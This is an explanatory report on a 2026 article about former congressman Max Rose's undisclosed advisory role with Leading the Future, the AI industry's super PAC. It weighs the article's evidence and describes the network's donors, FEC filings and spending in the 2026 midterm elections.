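# The American Prospect's report on Max Rose and the AI industry

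## What was reported about Max Rose, and who are the people and groups involved?

Max Rose is a former Democratic congressman from Staten Island, New York. He advises both VoteVets, a political network that helps veterans win office, and Leading the Future, the artificial intelligence industry's main super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). On August 31, 2026, the progressive magazine The American Prospect, in collaboration with the investigative news outlet The Lever, published "Vets for AI", an article about his role at Leading the Future. Luke Goldstein, the Lever reporter who wrote it, called Rose "an operative for the artificial intelligence industry" and wrote that nobody had disclosed this role in Rose's television appearances or alongside his opinion articles.

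In May 2026, a New York Times article by Theodore Schleifer about the rival AI super PACs reported that Rose advises Leading the Future. Goldstein credits the paper with reporting this first, but calls the role "less well known". He adds that nobody told viewers and readers about it while Rose was speaking or writing, which is what "undisclosed" refers to. Goldstein does not accuse Rose of breaking any rule, and he does not say when Rose began advising the group or whether it pays for the advice.

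Disclosure in journalism means telling the audience, at the time, about a tie that bears on what the speaker says. On television, it usually appears in the host's introduction or the caption under the guest's name. In an op-ed, an opinion article by an outside author, it appears in the line describing the author. The outlet controls that wording but often relies on what the guest or author has told it, so a missing disclosure does not by itself show who left it out. Goldstein identifies one op-ed, in the Washington Reporter, and faults the outlet because it "did not disclose the author's ties to the industry", but he faults no one in particular for television.

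Rose's tie to Leading the Future could be undisclosed in this sense even though the Times had reported it in May. If Goldstein is right about what the cable channels left out, someone who watched them in August without having read the Times report would have had no way of knowing about the tie. But his claim that the channels never disclosed it covers many broadcasts, so it may not be true of all of them.

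### What else Goldstein wrote

Goldstein begins with Rose's frequent appearances on cable news during the 2026 primaries. On MS NOW, Rose praised moderate Democrats who had won, including Luke Bronin in Connecticut and Cait Conley in New York. VoteVets had spent millions of dollars helping such candidates beat progressive opponents, so Rose was praising candidates whom VoteVets had paid to promote while he was an adviser to the group. Goldstein does not say whether MS NOW told its viewers about that. This first tie he raises does not involve AI, and neither do the television remarks he quotes, which are about candidates and the direction of the Democratic Party.

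In an op-ed for the Washington Reporter, which Goldstein calls right-wing, Rose wrote that AI "is being applied to problems we have actually wanted technology to solve". Goldstein compares this with a 2019 hearing that Rose chaired, where, on the subject of removing terrorist content, Rose complained that social media companies were claiming "that AI can accomplish everything". Goldstein concludes that Rose has "apparently shifted his views". The word "apparently" is needed because Rose could have doubted AI's usefulness for content moderation in 2019 and still been hopeful about its other uses.

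Goldstein speculates that Leading the Future "could also have tapped" Rose to strengthen the industry's ties with senior Democrats, because VoteVets is close to the party's leadership. But he reports that VoteVets and Leading the Future had not yet taken the same side in any Democratic race. The connection he draws is through a donor, the hedge fund executive Stephen Mandel, who is one of VoteVets' largest individual contributors in 2026 and has invested heavily in building data centres. Goldstein adds that Peter Kauffmann, another figure at VoteVets, speaks for a campaign that lobbies for banks and credit card companies. This suggests that Rose is not the only person at VoteVets with outside industry ties, though the campaign has no stated link to AI.

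Goldstein also describes Leading the Future's record in the primaries, especially its spending against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. He compares the group's methods with those of the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. The two efforts have a leader in common. Josh Vlasto, now the head of Leading the Future, used to be the main spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that crypto companies fund, and he remains one of its advisers.

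The only outside commentator in the article is Usamah Andrabi, the spokesperson for Justice Democrats, an advocacy group that works to elect progressives. Andrabi describes a "revolving door" between the Democratic establishment and corporate lobbies, and argues that voters must now wonder whether candidates backed by VoteVets are also the choice of "the pro-Trump AI lobby". (Two of Leading the Future's large donors, Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, are prominent supporters of Donald Trump.) Andrabi has a stake in the matter, since Justice Democrats and VoteVets want different people to win Democratic primaries. Rose and VoteVets did not respond to the two outlets' requests for comment. Goldstein does not mention asking Leading the Future, the Washington Reporter or any television network.

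### Rose's career

Rose was born in Brooklyn in 1986 and became an Army officer in 2010. He led a platoon in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, where an explosive device hit his armoured vehicle and wounded him. He received the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, and continued to serve in the New York National Guard. After active duty he worked for the Brooklyn district attorney and then as chief of staff at Brightpoint Health, a nonprofit that runs clinics. In 2018 he won New York's 11th congressional district by 53% to 47%. The district consists of Staten Island and parts of southern Brooklyn, and usually elects Republicans. In the House he belonged to two groups of moderates, the Blue Dog Coalition and the Problem Solvers Caucus, and chaired the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on intelligence and counterterrorism. He lost the seat in 2020 to the Republican Nicole Malliotakis by about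 the same margin. He then considered running for mayor of New York but decided against it within a month. He spent the first half of 2021 at the Pentagon, advising Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on COVID-19. In 2022 he ran against Malliotakis again and lost by more than 20 points. By 2024, according to Goldstein, he had joined VoteVets.

Goldstein writes that after losing his seat in 2020, Rose had "a stint in the private sector" and joined VoteVets. This leaves out his Pentagon post and his second House campaign, neither of which is hard to find. Foreign Policy for America (2022), an advocacy group that endorses candidates, backed Rose in January of that year as a former senior adviser at the Pentagon who was running for the district "once again". The omissions don't weaken the central claim, and the Pentagon post concerned the pandemic. But they make Rose look like someone who left electoral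 politics for business after a single defeat, when he was the Democratic nominee for Congress as late as November 2022. VoteVets had also endorsed him as a candidate before he took a post there.

### The two groups Rose advises

Leading the Future is a super PAC that began in August 2025 with money from AI executives and investors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026), they hope to fill Congress with "allies who support lighter regulation". The group spends through affiliated super PACs, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, described the goal as "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*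 (2026).

VoteVets is a roughly twenty-year-old network that backs veterans running for office, most of them Democrats, and runs its own ads for them. Judging by the headlines it collects on its website, journalists tend to call it progressive or liberal, but in the 2026 primaries Goldstein describes, it was helping moderates against progressives.

VoteVets publicly identifies Rose as a "Senior Advisor" in its press releases. One release included his attack on a new rule for rating veterans' disabilities, and another quoted him presenting a slate of four House candidates for the midterms as part of "a strong national strategy for Democrats". Goldstein cites no comparable announcement from Leading the Future and relies on the Times for Rose's role there.

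Holding two such roles at once is not unusual in American politics. Caleb Burns, an election lawyer at Wiley Rein, told CBS News for a report on consultants with ties to both campaigns and political committees that the rules let a consultant serve several clients, as long as one client does not pay for or subsidise work for another. Burns was discussing candidates' campaigns, where the law is strictest, and neither VoteVets nor Leading the Future is a campaign.

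The rules are strict because super PACs are exempt from limits that apply to ordinary political action committees (PACs). An ordinary PAC may give money to candidates, but the law caps how much it can take from each donor and how much it can give. A super PAC has no such caps, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must also report its income and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees federal campaign finance, which is why reporters can name Leading the Future's largest donors. The reports are much less useful for finding advisers. They list the people and firms a committee pays, so an unpaid adviser would not appear, and one who worked through a consulting firm might appear only under the firm's name.

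"Dark money" is political spending by groups that do not have to name their donors, many of which are nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives an example from AI politics: Innovation Council Action, which is backed by the White House adviser David Sacks and planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit of this type, Build American AI, which runs issue advertising. The rival network, which favours stronger AI rules, also has one, called Public First Action. Axios reported that the AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million.

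Goldstein doesn't use the term for either of these. He uses it once, for a "party within the party" that pushes Democrats towards the centre and that, he writes, has donor and organisational ties to VoteVets. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors. It can still be unclear whether the label applies, because a super PAC may accept money from a nonprofit and then report the nonprofit's name but not the people behind it.

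### The Lever and The American Prospect

Both publishers belong to the American left. David Sirota founded The Lever in 2020 after working as a speechwriter on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, and he has also been editor-at-large of the left-wing magazine Jacobin. But The Lever calls itself nonpartisan in *Informed Citizens Make Better Choices* and promises to report regardless of which politicians or parties it might offend. In Long Lead's interview *I’ve lived through the definition of insanity*, Sirota says "left" and "right" hardly mean anything and defines a journalist's job as holding power accountable.

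The claim to be nonpartisan is fair with regard to party, since the article criticizes both Rose, a Democrat, and VoteVets, which supports Democrats. But suspicion of corporate money in politics is also a political position, and it is The Lever's main subject. Tobitt, in *The Lever gets reader backing to expose corporate corruption*, describes the outlet's "bread and butter" as reporting on "how corporate power is making everything worse for the rest of us". Rose closely fits that focus as a former congressman who advises an industry's super PAC.

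The American Prospect had already taken a critical view of Leading the Future. In June 2026, Cooper (2026), in *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending*, introduced readers to AI Money Watch, a project of the progressive nonprofit Demand Progress that tracks this one super PAC. The summary under the headline promised to show "which pols are on the AI take". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), published the same month, describes the group more neutrally, as a super PAC backed by tech executives and investors who want rapid AI development and lighter regulation.

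"Vets for AI" carries the names of both The American Prospect and The Lever, but it is one article by one reporter and should not count as two investigations. Goldstein was a writing fellow at the Prospect before he joined The Lever, according to The Lever's staff page, *HOLD THEM ACCOUNTABLE*. The outlook he shares with his publishers is a better reason to be careful with his adjectives and nouns than to doubt a checkable fact, such as whether Rose advises Leading the Future. For example, "operative" suggests someone who carries out a client's orders, but Goldstein uses "adviser" when he gives the details.

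## How well does the published evidence support each claim?

Goldstein's narrowest claim, that Rose advises Leading the Future, has the best support. The New York Times reported it before Goldstein did, and neither Rose nor the super PAC appears to have denied it. The super PAC's reports to the FEC up to March 2026 list no payment to Rose. The claim that the Washington Reporter ran his op-ed without mentioning the role is plausible, but Goldstein does not date the op-ed, so readers cannot tell whether Rose was already an adviser when it appeared. The broadest claim, that no television programme ever disclosed the role, has the least support.

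### Rose's role at Leading the Future

Goldstein credits the Times with the news but does not quote the paper, cite a document or mention anyone who confirmed the role to him. He may well have checked the claim himself, but the only evidence his article gives for it is that one newspaper report.

The wording in the Times matters because "adviser" can mean a salaried strategist or a former politician who takes an occasional phone call, and Goldstein's paraphrase does not make clear which is meant. Schleifer's *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War* described cancelled ad purchases and frightened candidates in a feud between two AI super PACs, one allied with Anthropic and the other with OpenAI. A summary of that article on the news aggregator Feedbagel does not mention Rose. If this is the May article, his role was probably a detail in a story about something else, which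 would fit Goldstein's description of it as "less well known" three months later.

Rose has not denied the report that he advises a controversial super PAC, which is some evidence that it is true. His silence is not confirmation, since many people ignore reporters, but he could easily have denied a false report, and he had three months to do so before Goldstein's article came out.

The role's start date is less clear. Leading the Future dates from August 15, 2025, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC against two of the super PAC's affiliates. Rose could have started advising it at any time between then and the Times report. Goldstein's phrase "has been an adviser" could also describe a role that had ended, but he later writes "Now, as an adviser to Leading the Future", so he evidently meant a current one.

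Some of the article's other facts are easier to check, and they hold up. Goldstein puts the network's fundraising at $75 million and its spending against Alex Bores at nearly $8 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in a newsletter's online tracker of political spending, lists $75.1 million raised by the lead committee and $8.2 million spent against Bores. Campaign Legal Center gives a much higher total, over $125 million, but its list of donors seems to count $50 million twice, once under the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and again under the firm's two founders. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, shows how this could happen. It lists a $25 million contribution from the firm and also attributes half of that amount to each founder. Goldstein's accuracy on these figures is a reason to trust him on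 plain facts, though it doesn't prove his claims about Rose.

### "Operative" and "top adviser"

Goldstein reports nothing specific that Rose has done for Leading the Future, so the article gives no reason to prefer "operative" to "adviser".

The stronger word, "operative", may be less pointed than it looks, because people in American politics use it for almost anyone who works behind the scenes. Goldstein also calls Peter Kauffmann "another operative at VoteVets", so he doesn't seem to reserve the word for people who take orders from a company. Still, a reader who sees it next to "for the artificial intelligence industry" could easily think that Rose works for AI firms, when Goldstein reports only that Rose advises a political committee.

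"The artificial intelligence industry" is also a loose description of that committee. The phrase is partly fair, because AI executives and investors supply nearly all of the committee's money. But Anthropic has funded the rival network, so Rose advises one side of a dispute within the industry.

The summary that accompanies the article on social media calls Rose "a top adviser" to the industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, but the article does not support that claim. Goldstein uses "top adviser" only for Rose's position at VoteVets and does not say how senior Rose is at Leading the Future. Editors often write these summaries, and one may have applied the phrase to the wrong group by accident. The difference matters because many people who see a shared link never open the article.

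### Television appearances

Goldstein writes that Rose's role was "never disclosed in his television appearances", but he names only one channel, MS NOW, and the remarks he quotes from it are not about AI.

He also doesn't report how any host introduced Rose or what the caption under his name said. He doesn't say how many appearances he reviewed, or over what period. These omissions matter because of the word "never". A single broadcast in which a host mentioned Leading the Future would disprove the claim, and proving it would require a review of every appearance since Rose took on the role. The review would need recordings, since a transcript would usually miss a tie that appeared only in a caption.

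The claim could still easily be right. Television captions are short, and a producer who booked Rose to talk about primaries would naturally identify him as a former congressman or an adviser to VoteVets. But this is a guess about how television usually works, while Goldstein presents the absence of disclosure as an established fact.

The timing of at least some of the coverage is fairly clear. Goldstein says Rose had been celebrating Luke Bronin's success in Connecticut, which held its primary in August 2026. The Times had already reported the role by then, so a producer who searched for recent news about Rose could have found it.

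It is harder to say how relevant the role was to Rose's remarks. Leading the Future's affiliates spend heavily in Democratic primaries, so an adviser to the group could have an interest in how viewers see those primaries. But if Goldstein is right that Leading the Future and VoteVets had not yet backed the same side in any Democratic race, Leading the Future had not supported the VoteVets candidates Rose was praising. His tie to VoteVets was more directly relevant to those remarks.

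### The Washington Reporter op-ed

The op-ed claim is more specific, because Goldstein names the outlet and quotes the article. Rose argued in it that AI differs from the last generation of consumer technology, which "optimized for clicks and attention". Leading the Future clearly has an interest in that subject, so Rose's role is far more relevant to the op-ed than to the television remarks.

Goldstein leaves out the date. If Rose wrote the op-ed before he began advising Leading the Future, he had no such tie to disclose. If he wrote it as an adviser but before the Times report in May, the editors might have known about the tie only if he told them. After May, they could have found it themselves. Goldstein treats Rose as already an adviser when he wrote the op-ed. He may have good grounds for that, but he doesn't give them, and he would need to know when the role began to establish which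 came first.

He does not quote the author line. The Washington Reporter might have called Rose a former congressman, a veteran or a VoteVets adviser, and each would have given readers a different idea of why Rose was writing. A copy of the page from the day of publication would be the best evidence, because an outlet can change an author line later.

Goldstein writes of "the op-ed pages where he pens defenses of Silicon Valley", which suggests several articles in more than one outlet, but he identifies only this op-ed. There may be others, but the evidence he prints supports a claim about only one, and even that claim depends on the missing date.

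### Payments in the FEC filings

If Leading the Future paid Rose directly, its reports to the FEC should show it. A political committee has to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, along with the date, amount and purpose. The group's report for January to March 2026 lists no payment to Rose. An earlier filing, the FEC's *Itemized Receipts*, covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, and also lists no payment to him among the group's operating expenses. The table includes every payee the group named for its operating costs in those months, but not the much larger sums the group passed on to other political committees.

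| Payee | Stated purpose | August 15 to December 31, 2025 | January 1 to March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prusik Partners LLC | Consulting, legal fees, website services, travel and other costs | $385,699 | $279,372 |
| Schoen Survey Research LLC | Polling | $89,000 | none |
| Crosby Ottenhoff Group | Compliance consulting and postage | $37,169 | $28,521 |
| Wiley Rein LLP | Legal fees | $27,440 | $658 |
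| Two insurance firms | Insurance | none | $42,880 |
| Total | | $539,308 | $351,431 |

The records for the first quarter of 2026 almost rule out a direct payment. Leading the Future reported operating costs of $351,523.72, and the payments it itemised account for all but $92.50. It also reported no unpaid debts.

But a missing name is weak evidence, because every payee in the table is a firm. Even Josh Vlasto, who heads Leading the Future, does not appear, so the table is a poor guide to who advises the group.

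About three-quarters of the money went to Prusik Partners, a firm with an address in Henderson, Nevada. The stated purposes of these payments include consulting, legal fees, bank fees and travel, so Prusik may have paid some of the group's other suppliers and then billed the group. The reports list no subcontractors and do not name the firm's owners or staff, and nothing in them connects the firm to Rose.

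(Wiley Rein is also the firm of Caleb Burns, the election lawyer who explained the rules on consultants to CBS News. Burns was not defending Leading the Future, but the group is a client of his firm.)

These two reports end on March 31, 2026, more than a month before the Times article, so they could not show whether Rose became an adviser in April. Leading the Future has filed further reports since then, and in July Axios used the latest FEC filings to report how much money the AI groups still had. Any direct payment to Rose from April onwards should appear in Leading the Future's later filings.

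The group's affiliates are another possible source of payment, but their filings are even less informative. According to Campaign Legal Center, by the spring of 2026 Think Big had paid 96.8% of its money to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission, the affiliate for Republican races, had paid 94.4% of its money to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and listed Nevada mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, television advertising, direct mail and several kinds of consulting, but did not name anyone who did the work under Lantern.

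Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two super PACs broke the law by using these companies to hide the real recipients. The complaint, which presents only one side of the case, is not about Rose and does not challenge Leading the Future's own payments to Prusik Partners.

The legal question is when a committee must name the people its vendors pay. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its media firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract independently and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test, since they seem to work only for Leading the Future's network.

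In a later case, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, through one of its vendors. The FEC concluded that the campaign should have named Sorenson because he did no work for the vendor and took no direction from it. Commissioners have disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. In 2022, three of them defended dismissing another complaint about subcontractors, partly because they believed a committee must name the final recipient only when the vendor is a mere conduit.

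If Rose advised a committee through a genuine consulting firm, the committee's reports could lawfully omit him. No source suggests that he had an arrangement like Sorenson's.

The affiliates kept paying in the same way after the complaint. In a filing of August 21, 2026, ten days before Goldstein's article, Think Big (2026) reported spending $315,803 on direct mail and television advertising for Dan Koh, a congressional candidate in Massachusetts, and listed Lantern as the payee for all of it.

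Rose could also be advising the network through its nonprofit, Build American AI, which, unlike a super PAC, does not have to itemise its ordinary running costs for the FEC. The nonprofit's annual tax return should name its officers and best-paid contractors, but nonprofits file these returns months after the year ends, and a modestly paid adviser would not be listed.

The filings show only that Leading the Future reported no direct payment to Rose between August 15, 2025 and March 31, 2026. He may be an unpaid adviser, or he may receive money by a route that the filings do not show.

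### Replies and corrections

Goldstein does not mention asking Leading the Future, MS NOW or the Washington Reporter for comment, though each could have settled something he leaves open. Leading the Future knows when Rose started and whether it pays him. MS NOW could check how its hosts introduced him. The Washington Reporter's editors know when they published the op-ed and what Rose told them about himself, which would help show whether the omission was theirs or his.

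Goldstein may have contacted them without saying so. But reporters normally mention a request that goes unanswered, as he did for Rose and VoteVets, so he probably did not ask. This is a real weakness in his coverage of the Washington Reporter, because he criticises the outlet by name.

None of these three appears to have replied publicly since, and neither do Rose and VoteVets. The article carries no correction or later note, and there is no sign that MS NOW or the Washington Reporter has added a disclosure. Other news organisations don't seem to have followed up the story, but that is only a weak reason to doubt it, because an article about a former congressman's advisory role had to compete for attention with the last two months of the midterm campaign.

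## What is Leading the Future, and what did it do in the 2026 elections?

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, with an affiliated nonprofit, that wants Congress to set one national standard for AI in place of differing state laws. Its super PACs raised about $76 million for the 2026 elections and spent about half of it supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races. They spent the most, more than $8 million, attacking Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who then lost his primary to another supporter of AI regulation. By October the network was avoiding most close races. The candidate it had spent the most to help, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in November.

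### Committees, leaders and donors

Leading the Future, the super PAC that gives the network its name, collects donations but buys no election ads itself. It passes the money to Think Big and American Mission, which buy the television ads, mailings and text messages. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page in an online tracker of AI campaign money, reports that Think Big had taken in $25.03 million by mid-October 2026, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future.

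This arrangement lets the same donors support both parties while each ad comes from a committee that supports only one. Campaign Legal Center found the two affiliates' mission statements "virtually identical". Both affiliates promise to back candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose the others, and the statements differ only in the party they name. A Democrat who received a leaflet from Think Big would have to look up its filings to learn that it has the same funding source as a Republican committee.

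The network also has smaller parts. Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, began running ads only in mid-October 2026. American Mission Florida works at state level and received $3 million from Leading the Future in early 2026. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the network funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where AI regulation is in dispute. Build American AI, the nonprofit, has run ads and hired social media influencers.

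The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, come from opposite parties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that Vlasto had worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

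Seven donors account for nearly everything the super PACs have reported receiving from outside the network.

| Donor | Amount | Committee | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | $25 million | Leading the Future | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz, his business partner | $25 million | Leading the Future | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | September 2025 |
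| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | Leading the Future | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, investor | $500,000 | Think Big | October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission | 2025 |
| Perplexity, AI company | $100,000 | Leading the Future | August 2025 |

OpenAI itself is not on the list. The Brockmans gave as individuals, though reporters often describe the network as OpenAI's side of the contest.

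### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Leading the Future's funds at anywhere from $50 million to more than $140 million. Most of these figures are defensible, but they measure different things.

The earliest funding figure was $100 million, which the network announced at its launch in late August 2025. The super PAC had received only $25.1 million by then, from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, so the figure included money that donors had promised or that the organisers expected to raise.

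In its filings, Leading the Future reported receipts of $50.3 million for 2025, including about $210,000 in bank interest. It transferred $10 million to other committees and ended the year with $39.3 million. Another $25 million came from Andreessen Horowitz in early 2026, bringing total donations to $75.1 million. This is the source of the $75 million figure in Goldstein's article. Little seems to have come in over the following months. Axios reported that the super PAC had roughly $51 million at the end of March, and three months later, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates, it had $31.5 million.

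According to the news site NOTUS, the $125 million figure is the committee's own total for the super PAC, the affiliated super PACs and the nonprofits in the second half of 2025. The super PACs reported about $51 million in donations for those months, so some $74 million of the announced sum does not appear in their filings. Build American AI may have received much of it, since the nonprofit does not have to publish its donors.

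Some of the $125 million may also have been pledges the network had not yet received by December. If it had received all of the money by then, the $25 million that arrived in the next quarter would have brought its total to $150 million. In April 2026 the network put its total at "more than $140 million", although that could also mean $150 million.

Transfers between affiliates can also inflate a total. Citation Needed gives a combined figure of $80.8 million, including $5.5 million for Think Big. Think Big's only large outside donation was Conway's $500,000, so the other $5 million is probably a transfer from Leading the Future that the tracker had already counted. Without it, the network's super PACs raised about $76 million from outside donors. Goldstein's $75 million is close to that, but he calls it the total for the whole network, which could be much larger with the nonprofit's income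 included.

### What the group wants

American states write their own AI laws, and a company that sells nationally may have to follow all of them. Vlasto and Moffatt complained of "a patchwork of regulation" at the launch. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto asked instead for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". Congress could create one by passing a law to override state rules, which is known as preemption. The group says this would create jobs, protect users and help the United States stay ahead of China.

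Critics of Leading the Future say its real aim is weaker rules. In April 2026, Tech Oversight (2026) and other advocacy organisations wrote to five House Democrats whom Leading the Future had endorsed, urging them to disavow its support. They argued that preemption "would strip away safeguards for children, creators, and consumers" and leave little in their place. They also stressed that some of Leading the Future's donors support Donald Trump.

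A single national standard could be stricter than most state laws or much weaker, so the disagreement is mainly about what Congress would put into it. Some evidence supports the critics' reading. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years but created no federal rules. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. But that was before Leading the Future existed, and the group now says it wants "strong and smart guardrails". Three Democrats it endorsed for the primaries, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

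Voters often learn little about this dispute from the group's ads. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. It came closest when it praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

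### The model taken from Fairshake

In 2024, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, showed how an industry could use a very large fund to change how Congress treated it. Fairshake spent heavily against a few prominent critics, which warned other politicians that they might face similar spending if they opposed the industry. It also supported friendly candidates in both parties, so the industry would have allies whoever won.

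Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat. It also spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost. The Democrats it supported included Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won Senate seats. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* notes that both later voted for landmark crypto legislation. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, and began work on a wider bill that large crypto companies wanted.

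Leading the Future shares personnel and a major donor with Fairshake, as well as a method. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. But few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation, whereas an NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A politician who takes on an unpopular industry may gain supporters as well as a rich opponent, which makes the warning less frightening.

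### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, was Leading the Future's first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan and had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety.

Before signing that law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce the penalties for companies, which brought it closer to a similar law in California. According to CNBC, Leading the Future supported the final version but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter one. Its opposition to Bores also fits Fairshake's method of targeting a politician as much to warn others as to prevent his vote.

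Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, or 43% of everything it spent on candidates in the election cycle. Groups that favour stronger AI rules spent more than that to help him. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that Public First, the rival network, contributed about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a total of $19 million for all the pro-safety groups. It was the most expensive House primary of 2026, with outside spending alone passing $40 million.

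Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who received 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies he associated with the spending that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Bores lost the primary, but Leading the Future's ads against him may not have made the difference. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. We can't know how the primary would have gone without the ads, and the spending on Bores's side makes their effect even harder to isolate.

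The attacks may have helped Bores for a time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin supports AI safety laws and has an interest in showing that the industry's attack backfired. But Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, written when the group first targeted him, also described Bores as far behind the leading candidates. His rise could owe as much to the millions spent in his favour, or to months of campaigning.

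The result is a clearer failure if the aim was to keep supporters of AI regulation out of the seat. The spending may also have been meant to frighten other politicians, and the vote count doesn't show whether it did. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator quietly dropping an AI bill would be evidence that this worked, but such decisions rarely become public. At least one politician was not deterred: Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won in the same week's primaries.

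Leading the Future's record in other primaries looks much better. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. But most candidates backed by AI super PACs were sitting members of Congress, who usually win anyway. Supporting favourites can give a group a strong record and may also earn it their goodwill.

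### Public First, the rival network

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead Public First, a network with a structure similar to Leading the Future's. It includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both parties and passes money to the other two. Carson has said the network aims to show candidates that they can raise AI policy without fearing that "the Death Star" will come for them.

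The two networks disagree less about regulation than their fights suggest. Both favour some safeguards, including protections for children online. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that overriding them would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

Some of Public First's money is also harder to trace. Leading the Future's super PAC takes its money from named donors, while Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 from Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has said that its $20 million gift to the nonprofit may not go towards elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC.

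### The retreat before November

The AI networks spent far less after the primaries. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), counted $50.7 million in the primaries and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its network held $34 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings, adds that 31% of the $7.4 million went to competitive races, all because of one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

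Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, argued that the industry's richest donors were holding back because their support might hurt a candidate. Both are critics of the industry, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a poll in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said AI super PAC support would make them less likely to choose a candidate. However, a super PAC that favours tougher AI rules commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote.

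Leading the Future may have planned part of this pattern from the start. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants allies in both parties has good reason to spend early and in safe seats. That doesn't explain why Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

### The November results

The network's biggest general-election expense was the $4.8 million that American Mission and Building the Future spent to help Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Andrews had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline". In Montana, American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate who also lost.

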